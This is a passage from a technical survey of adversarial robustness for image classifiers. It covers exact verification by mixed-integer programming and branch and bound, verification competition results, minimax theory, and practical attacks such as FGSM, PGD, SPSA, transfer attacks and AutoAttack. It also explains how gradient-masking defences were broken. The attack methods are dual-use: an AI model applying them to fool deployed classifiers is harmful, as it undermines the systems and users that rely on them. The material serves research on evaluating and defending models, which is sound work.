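The $\ell_\infty$ adversary succeeds and the other two fail. Since the formula is exact, these failures prove that the model withstands every $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ perturbation of size 0.4 on this input. Dividing the margin by the dual norm gives the budget at which the margin reaches zero, which is 0.34 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.52 for $\ell_2$ and 0.6 for $\ell_1$.

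The same calculation works for several classes. For each wrong class, it uses the difference between that class's weights and those of the true class. In the four-pixel classifier, the differences are 8, −8, 2 and −4. Their absolute values add up to 22, which determined how fast the lead of "left" shrank.

Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, use the gradient to derive the best $\ell_\infty$ attack on linear and logistic regression, which follows the same method as the attack on the four-pixel image. On deep networks this method, known as FGSM, only approximates the best attack.

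### Why deep networks are harder

A deep network passes its input through several layers. Each layer computes weighted sums and applies a nonlinear function to each sum, most often $\text{ReLU}(s) = \max(s, 0)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network is linear, and the formula above applies, within any region of inputs where no ReLU switches between zero and a positive value. But an admissible set usually spans many such regions, and the network computes a different linear function in each.

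The sets are also very large. With the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget on CIFAR-10, each of the 3,072 values in an image file can take up to 17 levels, from eight steps down to eight steps up, which gives up to $17^{3072}$ images, or about $10^{3780}$. For a linear model, a formula still gives the worst perturbation directly, so size alone doesn't make the problem hard. For ReLU networks, however, deciding whether any perturbation in an $\ell_\infty$ ball causes an error is NP-complete. A proposed perturbation is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one whenever one exists would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

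One half of the proof relies on the network being linear once we know which ReLUs are positive. Given a list of them, standard methods can quickly determine whether some input fits the list and causes an error.

The other half is to translate a known hard problem into an attack. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a set of test networks that Edoardo Manino built this way from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true.

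In one version of the translation, each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For the clause above, $\text{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For each variable, $\text{ReLU}(a) - \text{ReLU}(2a - 1)$ is zero if $a$ is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between. The true class has a score of zero, and the wrong class has a score of minus the sum of all these terms. The wrong class can tie with the true class only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The allowed inputs form the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.5 around a uniformly grey image. An algorithm that always found the best perturbation, counting a tie as an error, would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem.

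NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many trained networks are much easier than these artificial ones.

### Exact answers from complete verifiers

Given enough time, a complete verifier either finds an admissible perturbation that fools the model or proves that none exists. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake do this by translating the network into a list of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU receives $s$ and outputs $t$, and $s$ can only lie between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. They add a variable $a$, which must be 0 or 1, and require

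$$t \ge 0, \qquad t \ge s, \qquad t \le u\,a, \qquad t \le s - l\,(1-a)$$

If $a = 0$, the first and third conditions force $t$ to be 0. If $a = 1$, the second and fourth force $t$ to equal $s$. The full list of conditions also includes the weighted sums in each layer, the limits on the perturbation, and the requirement that a wrong class outscore the true one. These conditions have a solution exactly when an adversarial perturbation exists.

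The time this takes depends less on the size of the network than on how many ReLUs can switch within $S(x)$, because the others need no variable $a$. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake verified an MNIST network trained with a provable bound on the loss. It had 4,804 ReLUs, of which an average of only 121 could switch per image at a budget of 0.1, and verification took 3.5 seconds per image. In a network of the same design trained on adversarial examples instead, 546 ReLUs could switch, and verification took 136 seconds per image.

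Solvers for such programs, and most of the leading verifiers, use branch and bound. They compute a bound on the worst margin for the whole set and, if it is too loose to be conclusive, split the problem into parts and compute a bound for each. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying neural controllers, describes splitting the problem by cutting the input region into pieces or by fixing whether a particular ReLU is on or off. The search ends when every part has a positive bound, which completes the proof, or when any part yields a successful perturbation.

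A small example shows the steps. Suppose the attacker controls one number $v$ between −1 and 1, and the margin is

$$m(v) = 0.6 - \text{ReLU}(v) + \text{ReLU}(2v - 1)$$

The lowest margin is 0.1, at $v = 0.5$, so every attack fails. The simplest way to bound the margin is to treat each ReLU separately. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least $0.6 - 1 + 0 = -0.4$. A linear relaxation is tighter. It replaces $\text{ReLU}(v)$ with the straight line $(v+1)/2$, which is never below it on this range, and uses the fact that $\text{ReLU}(2v-1)$ is at least 0 and at least $2v-1$. This gives a bound of −0.15. (One gets the same relaxation by letting $a$ take any value between 0 and 1 in the conditions above.)

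Both bounds are negative, so neither proves that the margin is positive. Splitting at $v = 0$ gives two cases. For negative $v$, the first ReLU is 0, so the margin is at least 0.6. For positive $v$, the first ReLU equals $v$, and the bound becomes 0.1. Both new bounds are positive, which completes the proof. If the constant were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the bound for positive $v$ would be −0.1, and $v = 0.5$ would be a successful attack.

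Each split can double the number of parts, so the method becomes slow if hundreds of ReLUs need splitting. It helps to have both a good lower bound on the worst margin, from a relaxation, and a good upper bound, from an actual perturbation. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) finds the perturbations by solving an exact nonlinear version of the problem, and stops when the two bounds nearly meet. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, its upper bounds were much tighter than those from projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that takes small steps to increase the loss and projects back into the perturbation set.

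### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

An incomplete verifier relies on relaxations alone. Its proofs are valid, but it leaves some robust inputs undecided. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake found that the best incomplete method they compared could only prove a lower bound less than half the true size of the smallest adversarial $\ell_\infty$ perturbation. Relaxations have since improved. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) presents one that verified more images on its benchmarks without splitting than strong branch-and-bound verifiers did with 150 seconds per image.

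Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. Every such input is robust, and no attack can succeed on a robust input. Therefore

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

For a few networks, the certified accuracy, the exact worst-case accuracy and the accuracy under attack are all available. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake tested four MNIST networks of the same design, each trained for a different $\ell_\infty$ budget. For each of the 10,000 test images, they determined whether any perturbation within the budget causes a misclassification. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies. The certified figures come from an earlier incomplete verifier, and the attack is PGD.

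| Budget | Certified accuracy | Robust accuracy (exact) | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% |
| 0.2 | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% |
| 0.3 | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% |
| 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% |

PGD overstated robust accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points at a budget of 0.1, but by almost ten at 0.4. It was most likely to miss a successful perturbation of an image when the smallest one was close to the budget. These results come from small networks and one version of PGD, so the size of the gap may not hold for other networks or attacks.

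### How far verifiers reach

The annual verification competition gives a rough picture of what is now possible. In 2026, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, solved 3,108. A deliberately simple baseline, which runs PGD and then a relaxation without splitting, solved 1,551.

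These figures do not mean that verifiers can handle 94% of the networks in use. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but it accounts for only 18 problems, and some of those let the attacker change a single pixel. The two vision transformers have two or three layers, fewer than 80,000 parameters and a budget of $1/255$. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same VGG-16 and transformers for the previous year.

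Networks that researchers train to be easy to verify still strain the tools. Ladner and colleagues report results for six of them, with 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. Four are for CIFAR-10:

| Network and budget | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, $2/255$ | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide, $2/255$ | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
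| Standard, $8/255$ | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide, $8/255$ | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Because an undecided image may or may not be robust, robust accuracy at $2/255$ lies between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide network. The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide one may be more robust.

At $8/255$, the best certified accuracy in the table is about 35%, whereas the best model of Bartoldson and colleagues had 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. The figures come from different networks, and the first is a lower bound on accuracy against the worst-case adversary, while the second is an upper bound. A user who needs a proof of robustness currently has to accept a much less accurate model.

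A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer and the fourth-placed tool had 94. To catch such errors, one set of test problems contains hidden counterexamples that are hard for PGD to find. Rounding can also cause errors. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but the network runs in finite precision, so a verifier's result can be wrong for the network as it actually runs if the margin is extremely close to zero.

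### What the last move is worth

The worst-case adversary sees the finished model before it chooses. Frank and Niles-Weed study how much this helps in two-class problems where the defender may choose any function $f$ (with only a mild technical restriction) and the loss is a decreasing function $\varphi$ of the margin. Let $\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{D})$ be the set of data distributions that the adversary can produce by moving every input by at most $\varepsilon$ and leaving the labels alone. They prove that

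$$\inf_f \sup_{\mathcal{D}' \in \mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{D})} \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}'}\big[\varphi(y f(x))\big] = \sup_{\mathcal{D}' \in \mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{D})} \inf_f\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}'}\big[\varphi(y f(x))\big]$$

where "inf" is the counterpart of "sup" for minimisation. On the left, the defender commits first, as in the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues. On the right, the adversary has to commit to the perturbed data first, and the defender then picks the best classifier for them. The result is the same, so neither player gains from the order of moves. Frank and Niles-Weed also prove that an optimal classifier and an optimal attack exist.

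Pydi and Jog had earlier proved a similar theorem for the 0–1 loss, and an example with two points on a line shows why it holds. Suppose class $-1$ is always at 0, class $+1$ is always at 1, and the two are equally common. If the adversary has a budget of 0.6 and commits first, it can move both points to 0.5, where they are indistinguishable and every classifier is wrong half the time. If the defender commits first, it can always answer $+1$ and be wrong half the time whatever the adversary does.

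The theorem compares optimal players, and a trained network is rarely optimal. With a budget of 0.4 in the same example, a classifier that switches from $-1$ to $+1$ at 0.5 is never wrong, so an adversary who commits first achieves nothing against the best response. But if training puts the switch at 0.2, an adversary who can see this moves the first point to 0.3 and causes an error on half the data. Moving last therefore helps the adversary against real models because it can exploit the trained model's particular mistakes.

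In the theorem, an optimal attack works equally well against every optimal classifier, because it depends on the data and not on any one model. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that this may help explain why perturbations made for one network often fool another. They leave computing such an attack as an open problem.

They proved the theorem for surrogate losses because people minimise these in training. But a model with near-optimal surrogate risk may still make far more errors under attack than necessary. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, gives an example in which both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius $\varepsilon$. The classes are indistinguishable, so the best possible error is 50%, which a constant answer achieves. Suppose a function is very slightly positive everywhere except at the centre, where it is very slightly negative.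 Its values are close to zero, so any convex loss, such as cross-entropy, is close to its optimum. Yet the adversary can move every $+1$ input to the centre and every $-1$ input off it, which makes the error 100%. No convex loss avoids this problem for all data distributions. Frank considers the example atypical, however, and proves for certain non-convex losses that the excess error under attack is at most a constant times the excess surrogate risk.

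### The best attack as a single function

An attacker usually solves a new problem for each input. Haldar and Song instead look for one function $\lambda$ that turns any input and label into a perturbation:

$$\max_{\lambda \in \mathcal{F}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,\, x + \lambda(x,y),\, y)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is a family of functions whose outputs stay within the budget. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains $A^*$, its best function does as much damage as the worst-case adversary. An attacker limited to constant functions can only use a universal perturbation. The useful question is how rich $\mathcal{F}$ must be to match the worst-case adversary.

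Haldar and Song study the ideal attack by imagining a particle that starts at $x$ and moves in whichever direction increases the loss fastest, sliding along the boundary of the ball if it gets there. Starting points that lead to the same peak form a region. The particle's final position changes smoothly with its starting point within a region, but can jump at the border between two regions. For smooth models, under some further conditions, they show that the ideal attack is a piecewise smooth function of this kind and that a neural network can approximate it as closely as desired. In the linear case, the pieces are constant.

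Once trained, such a network produces perturbations for new inputs without computing gradients or even using the target model. The theorem establishes that a good attack network exists, but training is a separate optimisation problem and may produce a much weaker attack.

### Are worst cases too rare to matter?

One objection to the whole approach is that a model may fail on a tiny fraction of the admissible set and work everywhere else. Robust accuracy treats this model no better than one that fails on every perturbation. Probabilistic robustness, which Webb and co-authors introduced in 2018, measures the fraction instead. As Zhang and colleagues define it, one chooses a probability distribution $p$ for the perturbed input $x'$ and computes

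$$\text{PR} = \Pr_{x' \sim p}\left[\max_{i \ne y} z_i(x') - z_y(x') < 0\right]$$

which is the probability that the model is still right. If an attacker of the four-pixel classifier picks one of the sixteen patterns of size 0.05 at random, PR is 13/16, or 81%. The worst-case adversary always succeeds on the same image.

Estimating PR is much easier than finding the worst case, since anyone who can run the model can sample perturbations. If 10,000 independent samples produce no error, one can be 95% confident that the probability of an error is below about 0.03%, however large the network is. Zhang and colleagues also train for PR by generating several adversarial examples for each image and giving less weight to those with the highest loss, so that a few extreme cases do not worsen the model's general behaviour. They report that this consistently raises PR.

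PR suits disturbances that nobody chooses, such as sensor noise, provided that $p$ describes them well. But an attacker does not sample from $p$. Consider a linear model with 3,072 inputs, a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 on each, and a margin of 0.5. If each value moves up or down at random by $8/255$, the changes almost cancel, and the probability of an error is below $10^{-179}$. No feasible amount of random testing would reveal an error. By the dual-norm formula, however, the worst margin is $0.5 - 0.96 = -0.46$, and an attacker who knows the signs of the weights can reach it in one step.

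Rare failures can matter even without an attacker. Uesato and colleagues argue that some applications require knowing before deployment whether a model can fail in an unlikely but catastrophic way. High average performance does not rule out such a failure.

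## How practical attacks stand in for the worst-case adversary

Exact verifiers do not yet scale to most networks in use, so evaluators usually run a practical attack. Such an attack approximates the worst-case adversary by optimizing a surrogate loss instead of the 0–1 loss, and by searching locally, improving one perturbation step by step, instead of comparing all the perturbations in $S(x)$. Some attacks also replace the target with a substitute model, usually because the attacker cannot see the target's parameters.

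### Attacks can only overstate robustness

Let $A(x,y)$ be the perturbation that an attack returns. It belongs to $S(x)$, so its loss cannot exceed the maximum over $S(x)$:

$$L(\theta,\, x + A(x,y),\, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S(x)} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Averaging over all inputs preserves the inequality, so $\hat{R}(\theta, A) \le R(\theta)$, where $R(\theta)$ is the adversarial risk, the average of the right side, and $\hat{R}(\theta, A)$ is the average loss that the attack achieves. With the 0–1 loss, this means that accuracy under attack is at least as high as robust accuracy. The inequality holds however the attack searches, even if it follows a poor surrogate loss or works on the wrong model, as long as the perturbation is admissible and the evaluator scores it on the real target.

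Uesato and colleagues call the difference the model's obscurity to the attack:

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, A) = R(\theta) - \hat{R}(\theta, A)$$

With the 0–1 loss, obscurity is the share of inputs that some admissible perturbation causes the model to misclassify but the attack does not. A model is transparent if its obscurity is low for some efficient attack.

Ordinary test error measured on a small random sample may be too high or too low, and a larger sample brings it closer to the truth. Error measured with an attack is biased low, because the attack can miss perturbations that cause mistakes. Reducing this bias takes a better search, since the attack will keep missing the same kinds of perturbation on a larger sample.

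Computing obscurity requires knowing the adversarial risk, but a second attack gives a lower bound. If a model keeps 75% accuracy under one attack and 10% under another, its obscurity to the first is at least 65 percentage points. Combining attacks image by image can tighten this bound. If one attack fools images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another fools images 31 to 70, each leaves an accuracy of 60%, but only 30 images withstand both.

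### One step along the gradient

The simplest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived by treating the loss as linear around $x$:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

Within an $\ell_\infty$ ball, the right side is largest when every entry of $\delta$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as the matching entry of the gradient:

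$$\delta = \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attack needs the image, its label, the budget and one gradient, which takes about as much computation as one training step. It returns an image in which every value has moved by $\varepsilon$, except where values were clipped to the brightness range.

FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation for logistic regression. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that deep networks are also close to linear, and FGSM with the same budget caused an error rate of 89.4% in a deeper network trained on all ten digits.

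Later measurements are evidence against the assumption that the network is approximately linear near $x$. According to *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), an image and its FGSM version usually lie in different linear regions of the network, and the network is less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The gradient at $x$ can therefore predict the loss at distance $\varepsilon$ poorly.

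A small example shows how FGSM fails. Suppose the attacker controls one number $v$ between −1 and 1, the original input has $v = 0$, and the margin by which the true class leads is

$$m(v) = 0.45 - v + \text{ReLU}(2v - 1)$$

The margin falls from 0.45 at $v = 0$ to −0.05 at $v = 0.5$, then climbs back to 0.45 at $v = 1$. The model is wrong only for $v$ between 0.45 and 0.55. The gradient at the start points towards larger $v$, so FGSM jumps past the errors to $v = 1$ and fails because the model is correct there.

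Carlini and colleagues point out that FGSM was meant to demonstrate how linearly neural networks behave and "was never intended to be a strong attack". Several defences stop FGSM almost completely but don't stop other attacks.

### Many steps with projection

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. For an untargeted attack within an $\ell_\infty$ ball, the attacker chooses a surrogate loss $\hat{L}$, a step size $\alpha$, a number of steps $K$ and a number of starts $N$. The procedure is:

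1. If the model misclassifies $x$ itself, return the zero perturbation and stop.
2. Draw a starting perturbation $\delta_0$ at random from $S(x)$, and set $k = 0$.
3. Compute the gradient $g = \nabla_x \hat{L}(\theta, x+\delta_k, y)$.
4. Take a step and project it back into the set: $\delta_{k+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big(\delta_k + \alpha\, \text{sign}(g)\big)$.
5. If the model misclassifies $x + \delta_{k+1}$, return $\delta_{k+1}$ and stop.
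6. Otherwise add 1 to $k$, and go back to step 3 if $k < K$.
7. After $K$ steps without success, go back to step 2. After $N$ starts, report failure.

The method is called "descent" because it minimises the negative loss, which is the same as raising the loss. For other norms, only the direction of the step changes. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule that the step follows the direction of norm 1 that raises the loss fastest. For $\ell_2$, this is the gradient divided by its length. For $\ell_1$, the step changes only the entry whose gradient is largest in absolute value.

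In the one-number example, PGD can still fail. From $v = 0$ with a step size of 0.2, it moves to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.6 the margin is rising, so PGD turns back to 0.4 and then alternates forever between 0.4 and 0.6, where the margin is 0.05. Random starts help. The steps are 0.2 apart and the region of errors is 0.1 wide, so half of all starting points lead to a success, and ten independent starts all miss with probability $1/1024$. A smaller step size also helps, because a step of 0.1 from 0.4 lands on the lowest point.

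The settings also matter on real networks. Gowal and colleagues report that the most popular version, which uses sign steps of about $\varepsilon/10$ and the cross-entropy loss, was suboptimal on every model and dataset they tried in a year of testing. As a starting point, they preferred the margin loss and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of each step to past gradients, with the step size cut tenfold halfway through and again after three quarters of the steps. They still had to tune these settings for each model.

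Adding restarts does not always make up for a weaker attack. On CIFAR-10, the MultiTargeted attack with a single start per wrong class reduced accuracy more than ordinary PGD with hundreds of starts. For some images, almost no starting point leads ordinary PGD to an adversarial example.

There is little theory about how well the search does. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) proves that projected gradient ascent gets close to a local maximum in a polynomial number of steps. The proof covers wide networks with a single hidden layer and random weights, under a small $\ell_2$ perturbation budget, so it describes only the beginning of training. The local maximum may also be well below the global one.

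### The case for PGD as a universal adversary

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on a few images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from 100,000 random points in each image's $\ell_\infty$ ball and continuing until the loss stopped rising. They expected a hard problem with many local maxima. They did find many, about as far apart as random points in the ball, but for each image the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers, on both ordinary networks and networks trained for robustness.

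From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher maxima than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such "first-order" attacks. They compared this to modern cryptography, which guarantees security only against adversaries with a realistic amount of computing time. Since nearly all of machine learning relies on first-order methods, security against them seemed a useful guarantee.

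They also said that the experiment did not rule out isolated maxima with much higher loss. If all 100,000 random starts miss a maximum, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starting points lead to it. But in a space with 3,072 dimensions, a box whose sides are 99% as long as those of the $\ell_\infty$ ball fills only $0.99^{3072}$ of the ball's volume, or about $4 \times 10^{-14}$. If only the points in that box led to a higher maximum, 100,000 random starts would almost certainly miss it.

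The clustering was also in cross-entropy loss rather than in errors. When an image is close to being misclassified, a small difference in loss can decide whether the attack succeeds.

Better searches lowered the measured accuracy slightly. In 2017, the robust CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept about 46% accuracy under their strongest attack. Their public leaderboard later listed 45.21% for PGD with 20 steps and 10 starts. In 2019, Gowal and colleagues lowered this to 44.51% with 1,000 steps and 180 starts, then to 44.03% with a combination of MultiTargeted and ordinary PGD that used about as many gradients. The drop from 45.21% to 44.03% corresponds to 118 of the 10,000 test images.

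MultiTargeted is also a first-order attack, so PGD on one fixed loss was not the best first-order attack. But two years of effort against a public target improved on PGD by only about two percentage points, which is good evidence that PGD was close to the best gradient attack on this network. It is weaker evidence about the worst case, because 44.03% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy and the networks in the experiment all had well-behaved gradients.

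### Searching without gradients

An attacker who cannot obtain a useful gradient can estimate one from the model's outputs. Uesato and colleagues turned an optimisation method from 1992, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), into such an attack. It needs the class scores for any input the attacker submits, but not the parameters. Let $J(x)$ be the margin loss at $x$. At each step, the attack draws $n$ random vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ whose entries are all 1 or −1, submits the current image with a small multiple $h$ of each vector added and then subtracted, and computes

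$$g = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{J(x + h v_i) - J(x - h v_i)}{2h}\; v_i$$

It then steps in the direction of $g$ and projects, as PGD does.

For the four-pixel classifier, the margin loss changes at rates of −8, 8, −2 and 4 per unit of brightness (top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right). Suppose the random vector is (1, 1, −1, 1). The fraction equals $-8 + 8 + 2 + 4 = 6$, so the estimate is (6, 6, −6, 6), which has the wrong sign for the top left pixel because the changes to the other pixels outweigh its own effect. Averaging over all sixteen possible vectors cancels these errors and gives the exact gradient. A photograph has thousands of values that interfere in this way, so the attack needs to average over many vectors.

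Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA with 8,192 vectors per step for up to 100 steps, which takes about 1.6 million evaluations per image if the attack runs to the end. Using fewer vectors can make the attack much weaker. On 100 images and an undefended ImageNet classifier, SPSA with 256 vectors per step left accuracy at 29%, while 8,192 vectors reduced it to zero. Someone who used only 256 vectors might have concluded that the undefended network was somewhat robust.

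Besides not needing the model's parameters, SPSA is less affected by small kinks and flat steps in the loss, because it compares points a finite distance apart, whereas a gradient describes an infinitely small neighbourhood. It has trouble with models that behave randomly, because random changes in the scores swamp the small differences it measures. Carlini and colleagues describe such models as the most common reason that gradient-free attacks fail. SPSA also cannot attack a model that outputs only a label, but slower attacks that follow the boundary between two classes can.

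### Attacking a substitute model

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs PGD or a similar attack on a substitute model whose parameters are available, then submits the result to the target. This often works even when the two models have different designs and training data. Carlini and colleagues recommend using a substitute as similar to the target as possible and perturbations that make it misclassify with high confidence, preferably ones that fool several substitutes at once. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of what attackers know in published attacks on image classifiers, found that knowledge of the training data or training process can make a transfer attack almost as effective as one with access to the model.

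A search on the substitute optimizes the wrong objective. Even if it finds the worst perturbation for the substitute, that perturbation may have no effect on the target. More computing time does not fix this, whereas it usually helps PGD on the target itself.

A transfer attack occasionally reveals a fault in a white-box attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on FGSM perturbations, which reduced its error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. But FGSM perturbations computed on the original network caused the trained network to misclassify 19.6% of images. A white-box attacker could have used the same perturbations, so FGSM on the trained network must have missed successful perturbations for at least 1.7% of images.

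### Defences that hid their gradients

By 2018, many published defences appeared to withstand gradient attacks. Uesato and colleagues tested several of them with SPSA, or with PGD on the complete defended model. The table gives accuracies under their attack and under the kind of attack used in the original evaluation, which they reran under common conditions.

| Defence | Test | Earlier attack | Stronger attack |
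|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend: a generative model cleans the image first | CIFAR-10, $8/255$ | 75% | under 10% |
| A trained denoising network | ImageNet, $2/255$ | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, $2/255$ | 36% | under 1% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, $2/255$ | 15% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, $8/255$ | 47% | 51% |

Adversarial training was the only defense whose accuracy did not fall comparably. SPSA was weaker than PGD against it, and the share of images on which SPSA succeeded and PGD failed was only 0.2%. The PixelDefend figure comes from only 100 images because each run took so much computation, but other researchers obtained 9% in the same year by a different method.

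Ordinary PGD on the whole system was enough to break the denoising defence, because the denoiser was differentiable from end to end. The defence had won a competition, but against attackers who did not know which defence they faced. Its developers' "white-box" test used perturbations computed on the undefended classifier and transferred to the defended one.

Most of the others had a subtler problem called gradient masking, in which small adversarial perturbations still exist but following the model's gradient does not find them. Suppose the four-pixel classifier first rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1. A very small change to the original image then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and FGSM returns the original image. But an adversarial perturbation still exists within a budget of 0.06. Darkening the left column and brightening the right one changes the rounded image to 0.5 and 0.6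 in the top row and 0.6 and 0.5 in the bottom row. The logits become 5.2 for "left" and 6.8 for "right", even though the left column of the perturbed image is still brighter before rounding.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on designs that made gradients useless to an attacker, and they broke six of these completely and one partly. They identified three causes of useless gradients and showed how an attack can overcome each.

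- Some defences contain an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression. The attacker runs the real defence to get the output, but computes the gradient as if the operation were a similar smooth one. In the four-pixel example, the attacker can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient. FGSM then gets the right signs and succeeds in one step.
- Some defences are random, so that a gradient computed once is misleading the next time. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. The developers of the resizing defence had called a stronger attack over more random choices "computationally impossible", but averaging reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to zero.
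- Some defences run a long computation on the input, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes on its way back through it. The attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the long computation, or replaces it with a simple approximation when computing the gradient, which is how they broke PixelDefend.

Athalye and colleagues could not lower the accuracy claimed for adversarial training, but they found that it can work poorly when the attack used in training is weak. One defence encoded each brightness value as a row of zeros and ones, then trained on perturbations from an attack designed for that encoding. Its developers reported 80% accuracy, but a better attack reduced this to 30%, lower than the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

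They also listed five warning signs of masking:

- a one-step attack beats one with many steps;
- an attack without gradients beats one with them;
- an attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images;
- random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The rounded four-pixel example shows the fourth sign, because FGSM finds nothing within the budget of 0.06 while about one random perturbation in eight fools the classifier. But the absence of these signs proves little. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises the later habit of treating it as a conclusive test.

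### Four attacks in one package

AutoAttack, a package by Croce and Hein, runs four attacks that tend to fail on different models and counts an image as misclassified if any attack succeeds. The user supplies the model, labelled images, norm and budget, and does not tune anything.

Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and adds some of the previous movement to each new step. With a budget of 100 steps, it checks its progress after 22, 41, 57 and so on, at shrinking intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and goes back to the best point so far. One version maximises cross-entropy, and the other uses the targeted DLR loss, running once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.

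The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses into another class. At each step it treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat, and moves towards it. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image, keeps those that help cause a misclassification, and stops after 5,000 queries.

For a few models, the accuracy under each attack shows why one is not enough:

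| Model | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| A CIFAR-10 defence by Pang and co-authors | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

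On the first model, the package came within 0.01 percentage points of the best result of Gowal and colleagues with a small fraction of the computation. On the MNIST model, random search did better than all three gradient attacks, which counts against the idea of a universal first-order adversary. Gowal and colleagues did reduce the same model's accuracy to 88.21% with PGD, but they used 1,000 steps and 1,800 starts per image. The defence by Pang and co-authors appears almost perfectly robust when the attack uses the cross-entropy loss, but switching to the DLR loss shows that it has no robustness. The last defence sets all but the largest outputs in each layer to zero, which disrupts the gradient so much that FAB found no adversarial examples.

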